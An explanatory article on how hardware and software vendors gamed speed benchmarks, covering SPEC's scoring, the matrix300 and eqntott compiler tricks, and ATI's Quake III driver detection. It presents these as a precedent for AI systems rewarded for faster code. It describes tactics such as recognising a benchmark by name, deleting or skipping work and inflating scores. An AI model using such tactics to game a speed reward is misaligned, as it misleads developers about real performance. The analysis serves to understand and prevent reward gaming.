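# Benchmark cheating by hardware and software vendors as a precedent for gaming speed rewards

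## What a speed score is and why companies game it

A benchmark is a fixed program, or set of programs, that people run to compare the speed of computers. Standard benchmarks exist for processors, graphics cards, phones and servers, and most of them reduce a list of running times to one number, where higher means faster. Buyers compare these numbers, reviewers publish them, and vendors (the companies that sell the hardware or software) advertise them. For more than thirty years, some vendors have also raised their numbers in ways that gave buyers little or no benefit. The documented cases range from a small matrix program in 1989 to an Intel tool in 2026. They are relevant to AI because developers now reward AI systems for writing faster code and often score the results in much the same way.

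### From running times to a score

A benchmark's workload is the work the machine has to do, including the input data. Two kinds of software sit between the workload and the hardware. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and the instructions two compilers produce from the same code can differ a lot in speed. A driver, supplied by the hardware maker, carries out a program's requests on a device such as a graphics card. So a vendor may be able to raise its score with a new compiler or driver instead of a faster chip.

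A time in seconds means little until there is something to compare it with, so benchmark makers pick a reference machine and divide:

speed ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes the best-known processor benchmarks, and its guide to the 2026 edition gives a real example. The reference machine, a Lenovo server with a 2019 chip, took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, while another machine took 2,956.313 seconds. SPEC divides the first time by the second and reports the result, 12.70, as the second machine's ratio for that program. To guard against lucky runs, the tester runs the whole suite two or three times. SPEC's tools keep the lower ratio from two runs or the median from three.

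A suite yields one ratio per program. SPEC combines these ratios with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. Here is an invented suite of three programs.

| Program | Reference machine | Tested machine | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 s | 300 s | 2 |
| B | 800 s | 200 s | 4 |
| C | 1,600 s | 200 s | 8 |

The product of the ratios is 64, the cube root of 64 is 4, and the machine scores 4.

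An ordinary average of the ratios would give 4.67, but Fleming and Wallace showed in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that comparisons based on such averages can depend on which machine is the reference. Suppose machine X runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 20, while machine Y takes 20 seconds for the first and 10 for the second. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% faster. With Y as the reference, X looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Using it lets SPEC change its reference machine without changing how any two computers compare.

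Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* describes a long debate inside SPEC before it settled on the geometric mean. SPEC chose it partly because it gives every program the same weight, so long-running programs don't dominate the score. Dixit, who worked at IBM, also thought that no single number could describe a computer's speed, and that SPEC produced one because of outside pressure.

Equal weight gives vendors a reason to target whichever program is easiest to speed up, however little time it takes to run. Suppose the vendor in the example makes program A run five times faster and changes nothing else. A's ratio goes from 2 to 10, the product goes from 64 to 320, and the score rises from 4 to 6.84, a gain of 71%. A fivefold speed-up of B or C would have produced the same gain.

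A bigger suite dilutes the effect but doesn't remove it. SPEC's first suite, from October 1989, had ten programs, and its overall score was the geometric mean of ten ratios (the tenth root of their product), as Case explained in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*. A fivefold speed-up on one program would raise that score by about 17%. In SPEC's 2026 suites, which have 12 to 14 programs each, it would still add 12 to 14%. Dixit praised the geometric mean as "relatively immune" to swings on individual programs, but these gains show that the immunity is only partial.

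### Who runs the tests, and who reads the scores

Before the late 1980s, vendors often tested their own machines in their own way. *SPEC Retrospective* (Henning, 2022) describes one vendor's 1985 performance guide, which devoted ten of its 164 glossy pages to instruction timings for seven processor models. All seven models came from that vendor, and outsiders had no access to the test, so readers could not use the guide to compare those machines with other vendors' machines.

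The computer companies Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun and the trade paper *E.E. Times* founded SPEC, a non-profit consortium, in October 1988 to fix this. SPEC (2026) reports more than 120 member organizations, including universities, and names AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA as members of the committee that develops its processor benchmarks. The companies whose products the test measures therefore help to write it, but each has a strong motive to object when a program favors a rival. In the early years, Dixit recounts, engineers from the member companies met for intense five-day "bench-a-thons" to get the same source code running on everyone's machines.

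SPEC still distributes its programs as source code, so whoever runs the test has to compile them and choose the compiler's options. A "base" result uses one common set of options, while a "peak" result allows separate tuning for each program. SPEC says that its processor scores depend on the memory and the compiler as well as the chip.

Private companies own the other well-known tests. Futuremark, a Finnish firm that the safety-testing company UL later bought and renamed UL Benchmarks, makes 3DMark, which measures how fast a graphics card draws game-like scenes. Primate Labs makes Geekbench, a test for phones and computers that comes as a ready-compiled app. Geekbench scores, like SPEC's, are relative to a reference machine. In Geekbench 7, released in July 2026, an AMD Ryzen 7 7700 processor is set at 2,500 points. Geekbench 6 assigned 2,500 points to an Intel Core i7-12700, so, as Notebookcheck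 warns, people shouldn't compare scores across the two versions.

Buyers, reviewers and chip designers all use these scores. SPEC describes its processor suites as a key tool for server buyers. Charles University (2024) in Prague lists scores from another test, PassMark, on its procurement site, and two of the desktop chips listed, both with scores above 34,000, are only ten points apart. Reviewers run the tests routinely. The method page *Our Laptop Performance Tests* describes three Geekbench runs with two idle minutes between them, and says the score is useful only for comparison. MediaTek, which makes phone processors, said in launch material carried by TechPowerUp that it uses Geekbench heavily to find bottlenecks in its hardware.

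Marketing is another reason companies game benchmarks. In *The Trouble with Benchmarks*, Barber, the president of a compiler company, called results "very important" in the workstation market because customers there cared so much about performance. Diefendorff (2000), in *Benchmarks Are Bunk*, accused marketers in the PC processor business of deliberately misusing benchmarks to create the impression they wanted. The Transaction Processing Performance Council, which runs benchmarks for database systems, said on its *Benefits and Liabilities* slide that engineers do great work once they have a measurable and repeatable goal, but that companies in a benchmark war can end up spending more on advertisements than on development.

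### The programs nobody measured

A SPEC score measures how fast a server runs a set of test programs, including one that plays Othello. Buyers use the score to estimate how fast the server will run their own programs, which no tester has timed. This works tolerably well most of the time, since a chip with faster memory or better arithmetic units will speed up a lot of software, benchmarks included. But the score depends only on the benchmark's programs, so a vendor can raise it by finding a change that speeds up those programs and no others.

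This can happen without bad intent. SPEC's guide describes a naive benchmark that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. Compilers may legally delete work that doesn't affect a program's output, so one compiler removes the loop and comes out a billion times faster than its competitor. The measurement is worthless even though the optimization is legitimate. In another of SPEC's examples, a program hits an error halfway through and appears to finish in half the time. SPEC therefore wants a benchmark to check its answers and to come with written rules on what testers may and may not do. It also concedes that no standard benchmark can replace testing your own application.

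Even the owners of a benchmark find it hard to decide what counts as representative work. Geekbench 5 gave each processor core a separate task, which made extra cores look very useful. Geekbench 6 had all the cores cooperate on one task. According to MacRumors' *Geekbench 7 Launches With Redesigned Multi-Core and GPU Benchmarks* (2026), Geekbench 7 uses several cores only where the real application behind the task would. Each of these revisions can move a processor with many cores up or down relative to its rivals, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

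*Improving Benchmarks*, a University of Maryland course page on benchmark design, warns that once a test becomes standard, there is "tremendous pressure" to tune products for it and to read its rules aggressively. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled stating it in a joking footnote in 1975: once a government relies on "a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". He had noticed that formulas predicting how much money people would hold were failing in most developed countries, nearly always for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

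For benchmarks, the regularity in Goodhart's law is the link between a computer's score and its speed on other programs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes an older wording of the law, in which regularities "tend to collapse" under pressure. This fits benchmarks better than saying the link collapses, because a much faster computer still usually gets a higher score. Gaming is most likely to mislead buyers when competitors are close, since a trick on one program can change which computer ranks first.

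AI developers face a version of the same problem. A speed reward is a training or selection signal that gives an AI system more credit the faster its code runs. A developer might give the system a working program to rewrite, time both versions on the same inputs, and set the reward to the original's time divided by the rewrite's. This reward is a speed ratio in which the original program takes the place of the reference machine.

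### Three questions to put to every case

Raising a benchmark score isn't cheating in itself, since benchmarks are supposed to reward vendors for making their products faster. A lecture on "benchmark engineering" at UMass Amherst covers a wide range of methods, including tuning the compiler with data from earlier runs, shutting down network services, hand-picking the processor, giving the chip special cooling, and making the compiler recognize the benchmark. Some of these would help an ordinary customer and some would not, and three questions help to tell them apart.

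A speed-up may depend on a feature that any program could have, such as a common type of loop, or on the identity of the benchmark, which software can detect from a file name, a checksum or a distinctive piece of code. Outsiders can often find out which by renaming the benchmark, or changing its code trivially, and timing it again, because a legitimate improvement should remain after such changes.

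Methods of raising a speed score can change the work done, the way it is done, or the conditions under which the machine runs. If a driver skips part of a picture, the machine has done less work, and the score is false even as a measure of speed on that benchmark. If a compiler reorders a calculation and gets the same answer sooner, the machine has done all the work, but other programs may not benefit. With special cooling, the test machine does run at the reported speed, but the customer's machine won't.

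*Which programs other than the benchmark gain?* A general optimization also speeds up programs that people wrote independently of the test. SPEC's rules call a method too narrow to do this a "benchmark special". This question is usually the hardest of the three to answer, because it requires timing software outside the suite, and the vendor typically knows far more than anyone else about where its method applies. The answers to the three questions can also conflict. For example, a driver might look for a benchmark by name, which is suspicious, but then swap in a faster routine that produces exactly the right output. An optimization may also help a handful of real programs and leave thousands untouched, and there is no obvious threshold for how many are enough.

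## Compilers and the matrix300 program, 1989 to 1995

Compiler writers were speeding up benchmarks without speeding up much other software well before SPEC existed. Two popular tests of the 1980s, Whetstone (1976) and Dhrystone (1984), were small artificial programs written to imitate the mix of operations in real software. Whetstone did floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), while Dhrystone worked on whole numbers and text. Nobody needed the results of either program, so both were vulnerable to compilers that delete unused work, like the one in SPEC's billion-loop example.

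### Deleting the work

Programmers call this dead-code elimination. Here is a toy benchmark:

```
total = 0
for i = 1 to 1000000
    total = total + i * i
print "finished"
```

Nothing after the loop uses `total`, so a compiler can drop the first three lines and leave a program that prints "finished" immediately. Removing unused code is helpful in ordinary software, which often contains leftovers such as debugging code that a programmer has switched off.

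Mashey (1995) recalled in a series of newsgroup posts, *gcc as benchmark?*, that dead-code elimination began to ruin small benchmarks in the mid-1980s, when better optimizing compilers became common. Mashey had helped found SPEC and worked at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Benchmark writers could prevent the problem by printing a result that depended on the whole computation, and Dhrystone's second version dealt with it. But Slater (1992) complained in an editorial in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that many companies were still quoting Dhrystone 1.1 more than five years after version 2 came out, because the old version gave bigger numbers.

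Other Dhrystone tricks kept the work but made it unrealistically easy. The program spent a lot of its time copying a 30-character string. Mashey described a compiler for Intel's i860 chip that padded the string to 32 characters, aligned it in memory and replaced the whole copying routine with four instructions. This made scores about 30 to 40% higher than expected. The copy was correct, but the method only worked when the compiler could see the string in advance, and real programs copy strings of all lengths. A compiler for an older Motorola chip produced code that would crash if Dhrystone's string were changed to another legal one.

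### How blocking sped up matrix300

SPEC designed its first suite, now known as SPEC89, to avoid these problems by using mostly real applications. One of its ten programs, matrix300, was an exception. It only multiplied matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and, according to a textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, spent 99% of its time in a single line of source code, so anyone who could speed up that line could speed up the whole program.

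The technique that did so, cache blocking, changes the order of the calculation. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. Two 4×4 matrices give 16 results, each needing four multiplications, for a total of 64. The processor can do these quickly if the numbers are in its cache, a small, fast memory nearby. Fetching them from main memory takes much longer.

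Suppose the cache holds only 12 numbers and the program works out the results row by row. Each row of results needs one row of A and all 16 numbers in B. B doesn't fit in the cache, so the program has to fetch it again for each of the four rows. It fetches A once and B four times, which makes 80 numbers.

With blocking, the program cuts each matrix into four 2×2 blocks and goes through them like this:

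1. Fetch the top-left block of A and the top-left block of B, multiply them, and keep the four partial results in the cache.
2. Fetch the top-right block of A and the bottom-left block of B, multiply them, and add the products to those partial results. The top-left block of the answer is now complete.
3. Do the same for the other three blocks of the answer.

Each multiplication of two blocks fetches eight numbers and uses each one twice before discarding it. There are eight such multiplications, so the program fetches 64 numbers instead of 80. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the size of the blocks. The table compares the toy example with matrices of the size used in matrix300, cut into blocks of 30×30.

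| | Numbers fetched, row by row | Numbers fetched, blocked | Multiplications, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrices, 2×2 blocks | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| 300×300 matrices, 30×30 blocks | 27,090,000 | 1,800,000 | 27,000,000 |

These counts are simplified, since a real cache fetches several neighboring numbers at a time, but the sizes are realistic. A 300×300 matrix of double-precision numbers (8 bytes each) takes 720,000 bytes, far more than the 64-kilobyte data cache that Dixit lists for IBM's POWERstation 550. Three 30×30 blocks take only 21,600 bytes.

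Customers didn't have to rewrite anything to get this benefit. Kuck & Associates sold KAP, a preprocessor that rewrote Fortran programs before the compiler translated them. KAP restructured matrix300's loops to make better use of the cache, and other companies bought or developed similar technology. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* reports that an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster on IBM's POWERstation 550, giving it a speed ratio of 729.8. The reference machine, a VAX-11/780, had taken 4,525.1 seconds, so the IBM machine needed about 6.2 seconds, down from almost a minute. The IBM machine's ratios on the other programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140.

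The same textbook supplement gives two explanations for the speed-up from blocking. The better one, in a caption, is that blocking substantially reduced the number of memory accesses. The other, in an exercise for students, is that blocking cut the number of instructions from order *n*³ to order *n*², where *n* is the width of the matrix, so the speed-up grows with the size of the data. That is wrong, because blocking only reorders the multiplications. A course by ENCCS on the same loop counts *n*³ multiply-and-add operations so long as the algorithm stays fixed, which is 27 million for *n* = 300. The IBM machine ran at 41.67 million cycles a second, so the measured time of 6.2 seconds is about 258 million cycles, or nearly 2,900 for each of the 90,000 entries in a matrix. That many would be hard to explain if the work per entry no longer grew with *n*, but it amounts to under ten cycles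 for each of the 27 million operations, and fewer in practice because the program multiplied matrices several times.

Matrix300's second weakness was that its input data were constants in the source code, where the compiler could see them. If a program sets *a* to 2 and *b* to 3 and then prints *a* × *b*, a compiler can do the multiplication itself and produce a program that just prints 6. Case warned that an aggressive compiler could eliminate most of the work in matrix300 this way. Unlike blocking, this would have produced a speedup that was no guide to the speed of customers' own programs, which normally receive their data after compilation. Case named no compiler that had done this, and attributed the high scores mainly to KAP.

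### What one program did to the score

Case put the gain from KAP at a factor of five or more, and Slater put it at up to ten. A gain on one program multiplied SPEC's overall score, the SPECmark, by the tenth root of that gain. The effect was larger on SPEC's separate floating-point score, SPECfp89, because SPEC calculated it from only six programs.

| Gain on matrix300 | Rise in SPECmark (10 programs) | Rise in SPECfp89 (6 programs) |
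|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | 31% |
| 10 times | 26% | 47% |

A buyer comparing two workstations could therefore see one lead by almost 50% in floating-point speed because of a single line of Fortran. Before the new compilers, matrix300 results had not stood out. In early results published by Tech Monitor, a DECsystem 5400 had a ratio of 10.4 on matrix300 and an overall score of 11.8.

It would be a stretch to call this cheating. Blocking gives the right answer and doesn't depend on recognizing the benchmark, so it would also have worked on the same program under another name. Scientists wanted it for their own work too, and a compiler that did it automatically would have been worth paying for. In *RS/6000 Model 320 FP Performance* (McCalpin, 1990), an assistant professor reports typing in a blocked matrix multiplication from a technical report and asks why it runs at only 12 million operations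 a second on his IBM workstation when he expected about 34 million.

Mashey took the same view. He had a rough scale of benchmark tuning that ran from sensible to dishonest, and he separated matrix300 from the bad cases, describing it as an example of better compiler technology that "just happened to blow away the benchmark". Near the dishonest end was a Fortran compiler that searched its input for the word "DONGARRA". Jack Dongarra wrote Linpack, a well-known benchmark, so when the compiler found his name, it treated the program as Linpack and produced perfect code for it.

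Matrix300 had too much influence on the SPECmark. IBM's enhanced compiler had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs in the suite. The only other program to gain was nasa7, also a collection of small numerical routines, and IBM had to use special compiler options for those two programs. Case concluded that blocking was legitimate and useful in many settings, but that the SPECmark overestimated how much it would help real applications. A laboratory that multiplied matrices all day might have seen a ninefold gain, but someone designing circuits or compiling software would have seen none, even though the SPECmark was the same for both.

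### SPEC's new suites in 1992

SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992. It dropped matrix300, partly because the program now finished in under six seconds on some machines, which made timing errors matter more. All programs in the new suites, known together as SPEC92, read their input from disk, so a compiler could no longer work out answers from constants in the source. The number of programs doubled to 20, six for integer (whole-number) work and 14 for floating-point work. Although the old SPECmark was popular, SPEC's members voted against calculating a "SPECmark92" because they considered the two kinds of work too different to combine in one score.

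With 14 programs, a tenfold gain on one would raise the floating-point score by 18% instead of 47%. These results from Dixit show a large change in scores.

| Machine | SPECfp89 | SPECfp92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM POWERstation 560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% |
| HP 9000/750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% |
| IBM RS/6000 340 | 88.7 | 51.9 | −41% |
| Silicon Graphics Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |

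Some machines changed rank. The IBM 340, for example, was 14% ahead of the Crimson on the old suite and 16% behind it on the new one. Integer scores barely changed by comparison; the IBM 560's fell about 4% and the SPARCstation 2's did not fall.

Slater blamed the fall in floating-point scores mainly on the removal of matrix300. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain IBM's loss. The IBM 560's score fell 40%, and undoing even a tenfold gain on one program out of six lowers the geometric mean by only 32%. The rest presumably came from other changes, including nine new floating-point programs. Sun's smaller loss fits Slater's explanation, because Sun had never raised its matrix300 score as much as its competitors had.

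Vendors were slow to give up the higher scores. IBM's press releases for its top system highlighted the old combined score of 100.3, although the same machine scored 93.6 on the new floating-point suite and below 50 on integer programs. Sun quoted only SPEC92 figures for its new SPARCstation 10. Slater called this laudable but noted that the new suite also made Sun look better against its rivals. SPEC stopped publishing results for the 1989 suite in June 1993.

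### Tuning under SPEC92

The integer suite was now the easier target because it had only six programs, so a gain on one counted for more than in the old ten-program SPECmark. Compiler writers concentrated on eqntott, a program that turns logical equations into tables. Weicker (1995) reports in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* that eqntott spent 79 to 85% of its time in one very small subroutine. Weicker, the author of Dhrystone, represented the German computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC.

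The subroutine compared two lists of 16-bit numbers, item by item, until it found a difference. One improvement was to check first whether two items were equal and, if so, move on to the next pair. Another was to load two or four numbers at once, as a 32-bit or 64-bit chunk. Mashey estimated that optimizing these few lines raised the integer score by 20%. The score is a geometric mean of six ratios, so one ratio would have to triple to raise it that much.

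People disagreed about whether the eqntott optimization was another case like matrix300. Weicker thought that loading several numbers at once was legitimate if a compiler did it properly. He compared it with blocking, since both helped the benchmark more than they helped most applications. Cliff Click, a Motorola engineer whom Mashey quotes, argued that the general technique would be valuable for jobs such as filtering images. But it was hard to do in general, so compilers mostly looked for code that closely matched eqntott. Mashey had no objection to a general version, but from what he had seen, compilers were using "very precise recognizers", and he put the eqntott optimization among those that made little sense elsewhere. On this evidence, it was harder to defend than the matrix300 optimization, because KAP's blocking worked on matrix code in general.

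A narrow optimization is also more likely to be wrong, since few programs exercise it. Intel's compiler had a bug in its version of the eqntott speed-up that could make the loop exit too early. The program still produced the right answer on SPEC's input data, so SPEC's output check didn't catch the bug. According to Mashey, people were calling it a 10% bug, meaning that a correct version would have kept part of the gain.

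SPEC's rules already banned software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but Weicker explained that the ban was hard to enforce because an unusually high ratio or suspiciously neat machine code is only a hint of a violation. He proposed asking whether the optimization produces correct code for all other programs, and whether programs similar to the benchmark speed up in a similar way. To find out, someone has to write a program slightly different from the benchmark and study what the compiler does with it, which is a more demanding version of the renaming test. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a compiler-testing company, published several such programs for eqntott. SPEC's members could not agree on whether SPEC should rule on individual optimizations, and SPEC dropped eqntott from its next suite.

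Vendors could also tune by choosing different compiler options for each program, which SPEC92 allowed. Some options gave the compiler information it could not get from the source code, such as the assumption that two pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) never refer to the same location. If the assumption is false, the program may crash or give wrong answers. Other options named particular subroutines for special treatment, and an ordinary customer could imitate this only after a long search.

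Changing the data type was a subtler trick. Some processors did double-precision arithmetic faster than single-precision, so a vendor could have the compiler convert a single-precision program to double precision. The program ran faster and its answers were at least as accurate, but its data took up twice as much memory. Customers with large single-precision data sets might have had to buy more memory to get the advertised speed, and the score no longer measured how the processor handled single-precision arithmetic.

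### Base and peak

In January 1994 SPEC's steering committee decided to introduce "baseline" results, starting that June. Tech Monitor reported that the rules came partly from a Hewlett-Packard proposal. A vendor could still publish a peak score but had to report the more restricted baseline score next to it. According to SPEC's FAQ (SPEC, 1995), the baseline was supposed to show what "a not so sophisticated user" would achieve. The vendor was also expected to be willing to recommend the options it used for the baseline to customers.

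SPEC wavered on requiring vendors to publish baseline results. According to a later Tech Monitor report, it decided that vendors only had to make them "available" instead of publishing them alongside their other results. The next suites, SPEC95, required baseline results in every report and made peak results optional. The rules for those suites (SPEC, 1994) directly addressed most of the tricks involving compiler options.

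| Compiler options | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of options | Same set, in the same order, for all programs in a language | Separate set for each program |
| Number of optimization options | At most four | No fixed limit |
| Promises about the program that the compiler can't check | Banned | Allowed under SPEC's general rules |
| Changing the size of a data type | Banned, with minor exceptions | Banned, with minor exceptions |
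| Naming a file, variable or subroutine in an option | Banned | Banned |

SPEC admitted in *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* that its limit of four options was arbitrary. It wanted to discourage long, obscure lists of options, and any cut-off would have done that to some extent. Case (1995), in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92*, described the two scores as SPEC's best compromise so far between developers who use every tool they can find and those who just pick a standard option. Both kinds of developer exist, so neither score is simply the true one, but the gap between them shows how much of a vendor's result depends on expert tuning.

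SPEC also considered compiler attacks when choosing the new programs. It preferred complete applications to small routines like matrix300, and the shortest program took more than 20 minutes to run on the new reference machine. SPEC reserved the right to change or remove a program if a vendor still found a way to exploit it.

The base rules restrict the options that a tester selects, but a compiler can also apply a narrow optimization under an ordinary option. SPEC therefore also had a more general rule that an optimization must produce correct code, and improve speed, for a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark or suite. If an optimization seemed to break this rule, SPEC could investigate and ask the vendor to remove it and submit new results. However, somebody had to notice the optimization first, and the published list of options would not reveal it. SPEC had the same problem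 with Intel's compiler almost thirty years later.

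## ATI's graphics driver and Quake III, 2001

Graphics drivers gave vendors more room for tricks than compilers did. A SPEC result at least lists the compiler options used, but a driver works out of sight while a game runs. The game sends requests through a standard interface, such as OpenGL or Microsoft's DirectX, to draw triangles, cover them with images and light them from a given direction. The driver turns these requests into commands for a particular chip, and the game's programmers have little control over how. The driver can also check which program is sending the requests. Reviewers mostly judged cards by frame rate, the number of complete pictures a card draws per second (fps).

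### The quick brown fox

Driver writers were gaming benchmarks by the early 1990s, when graphics cards mainly sped up windows and text. *PC Magazine* tested cards with WinBench, which drew a fixed sentence beginning "The quick brown fox". The driver for one card, the Hercules Graphite, kept a ready-made copy of the sentence in memory, which earned it very good scores. The magazine disallowed those scores, and a new version of WinBench removed the benefit of storing the text. Hercules then supplied a driver without the trick, and in April 1993 the card scored a mediocre 8.7 million pixels per second. However, it came first on a timed set of real applications, the kind of work buyers wanted done, finishing three seconds ahead of an ATI card.

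In *What were the tests that WinG did to evaluate video cards?*, Raymond Chen (2012), a longtime Windows programmer at Microsoft, described a cruder trick. He had heard the story around 1995 from a benchmark developer, and he named no company. In the story, a driver compared every string with the full fox sentence and, if they matched, drew it only one time in four, which quadrupled its text score.

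Tests of 3D graphics soon had similar problems. In 1998 ATI promoted a new driver, the Rage Pro Turbo, as making 3D graphics 40% faster. Tom's Hardware's *3D Winbench 98* confirmed a considerably higher score on the benchmark of that name, but frame rates in games stayed the same or, in *Incoming*, fell by 25%. The reviewer had already switched to testing with games, which seemed safer because a driver that speeds up a popular game at least helps its players.

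### From Quake to Quack

By 2001 reviewers relied above all on *Quake III Arena*, a shooting game that id Software released in 1999. It can replay a recorded match as fast as the computer can draw it and report the average frame rate. TargetPC called these replays "industry standard", and the review site HardOCP, in a passage that JT Smith quoted on Linux.com, called the game the world's "de facto 3D benchmark". A Quake III score was also useful to people who never played the game, because other studios used its engine, the code that draws the scenes. Weinand's *Radeon 8500 vs. Ti500* lists *Alice* and *Return to Castle Wolfenstein* among the games built on it.

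ATI's new card that autumn, the Radeon 8500, competed mainly with NVIDIA's GeForce3 Ti 500. HardOCP suspected that ATI had written the driver with Quake III in mind. To check, it used a program called the "quackifier" to change every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack" and save the result as Quack3. Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (2001) reported that Quack3 ran about 15% slower than the original on the same computer with the same driver. Shacknews' *ATI & Ducks* relayed HardOCP's later finding that the driver checked for the letters "uake", presumably to match both "Quake" and "quake".

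This is the best-known renaming test, but it wasn't the first. Raymond Chen (2004), in *Defrauding the WHQL driver certification process*, recalled a driver that ran Microsoft's "3D Tunnel" demonstration extremely fast until someone renamed TUNNEL.EXE to FUNNEL.EXE. The test is easy to run and doesn't require the driver's source code. However, it only detects a driver that identifies programs by name, and it doesn't show what the driver does differently. One Slashdot commenter wanted to see Quack3 run on an NVIDIA card, which would have been a sensible control because editing the file might have slowed the game on any card. But the edit changed the picture as well as the speed, which is hard to explain unless the driver was treating the two programs differently.

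### What happened to the textures

A texture is a flat picture that the graphics chip pastes onto a surface, such as a picture of bricks onto a wall. The chip reads colors from textures in memory as it draws, so smaller textures reduce the data it has to move and raise the frame rate. Games use copies of each texture at several sizes, known as mipmaps. Tom's Hardware's *ATI's Optimized Texture Filtering Called Into Question* gives the example of a long tiled hallway, where the nearest tiles need a detailed texture but the farthest cover only a few pixels and can use a small one.

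ATI's driver lowered the quality of Quake III's textures, but outsiders disagreed about how. The Register guessed in *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* that the driver compressed them more heavily. Slashdot commenters summarized a German article that pointed to two other changes: storing each color in 16 bits instead of 32, and using a smaller mipmap than the distance called for. Here is how much memory those two changes would save on an uncompressed 256×256 texture.

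| Version of the texture | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Full size, 32-bit color | 262,144 |
| Full size, 16-bit color | 131,072 |
| Next smaller mipmap, 32-bit color | 65,536 |
| Next smaller mipmap, 16-bit color | 32,768 |

Like cache blocking in matrix300, ATI's driver relieved a memory bottleneck, but it also changed the picture, whereas cache blocking had left the benchmark's answer unchanged. The Register could see the difference in full-size screenshots only by knowing what to look for, though it was plain at 400% magnification.

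### A better game or a false score

The Register thought the fuss was overblown. It argued that a graphics card consists of both hardware and driver, and that designing one normally involves trading some picture quality for speed. It would have considered it underhand to give reviewers a better driver than the public, but every customer got the same one. It also blamed the gaming community for treating frame rate in a single game as the ultimate test. Some Slashdot commenters added that people used Quake III every day, unlike an artificial benchmark, so ATI was giving its customers what they wanted.

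But players could already trade image quality for speed themselves, using Quake III's own settings. ATI made the choice for them and, as The Register conceded, told nobody until it was challenged. This misled reviewers in particular, because a reviewer who chose "high quality" on both cards would have thought they were doing equal work when the ATI card was using poorer textures. The game's menu might not have offered the same balance of speed and quality as the driver, as one commenter objected, but that doesn't explain why ATI kept quiet. Players may not have gained much from the extra speed either. The reader who sent the story to Slashdot saw nothing wrong with the tuning, but still called the additional frames "meaningless".

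John Carmack, who led the programming of Quake III, disagreed with ATI's defenders in a post excerpted in Shacknews' *The Carmack Speaks*. "Making any automatic optimization based on a benchmark name is wrong," he wrote, because a benchmark is meant to show how a whole class of similar programs will run. Someone buying a card to play *Alice*, for example, might reasonably have looked at its Quake III score, but the driver would not have applied its Quake III optimization to *Alice*, which had a different name.

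Carmack also argued that a driver should never automatically depart from the interface's rules for speed, even if its makers are sure nobody will notice. Games change, and a shortcut that is harmless in one version can break the next. He had seen this happen with Quake III and games derived from it, after driver makers made assumptions about which features would be switched on at a certain point. Intel's faulty eqntott optimization, harmless on SPEC's data, had a similar weakness. Before the ATI affair, The Register's *id Software's Carmack calls for OpenGL watchdog* (1999) reported that he had asked for a neutral body to test drivers, and that he would rather improve their quality than gain a few more fps in Quake III.

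His ban on name-based optimizations seems too strict for a game that people play. If ATI's driver had drawn an identical picture 18% faster, Quake III players would have benefited, and the score would have misled only those who used it to predict the speed of other games. ATI's actual driver is much harder to defend because it inflated the score even as a measure of Quake III's speed at the chosen settings.

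### The corrected driver

Weinand had found the Radeon 8500 slightly ahead of the GeForce3 Ti 500 in Quake III with ATI's old driver. ATI released a new driver in mid-November 2001, and AnandTech found that with it the two cards had identical image quality and the GeForce3 was slightly faster. These are AnandTech's results at a resolution of 1024×768.

| Game | GeForce3 Ti 500 | Radeon 8500 | NVIDIA's lead |
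|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III Arena | 217 fps | 209 fps | 4% |
| Wolfenstein (multiplayer test) | 150 fps | 145 fps | 3% |
| Max Payne | 89 fps | 84 fps | 6% |
| Serious Sam | 109 fps | 91 fps | 20% |
| Unreal Tournament | 124 fps | 85 fps | 46% |

In *RADEON 8500*, Weinand also found that the cards performed almost equally in Quake III after ATI removed the hidden texture reduction. Quack3 had run 15% slower than Quake III on the old driver, so ATI had apparently recovered most of that speed within weeks by legitimate means. ATI told AnandTech that its optimizations for the Quake III engine now worked in every game that used it. Wolfenstein did get faster, and at 1600×1200 the Radeon beat the NVIDIA card by 112 fps to 105. This was the kind of improvement Carmack wanted, because it benefited the class of programs that Quake III represented.

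The table also supports The Register's complaint about relying on one game, since even a score obtained without cheating was a poor guide to some other games. A buyer who looked only at Quake III would have thought the two cards nearly equal and missed a gap of 46% in *Unreal Tournament*.

### Filtering that changed under inspection

The next big argument about textures was over trilinear filtering and didn't involve program names. When a chip switches from one mipmap to the next, a visible line can appear across a floor or wall. Bilinear filtering blends four neighboring samples from a single mipmap, which leaves the line in place. Trilinear filtering hides the line by blending eight samples, four from each of two adjacent mipmaps.

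By 2004 both ATI and NVIDIA had a faster filtering method, nicknamed "brilinear". It blends two mipmaps only near the transition between them and reads a single mipmap elsewhere. Carmack told Tom's Hardware that this cut the average from eight samples to about six, as expected if about half the points needed eight samples and the rest four. ATI said it had used its version in the Radeon 9600 series for over a year without complaints about the picture.

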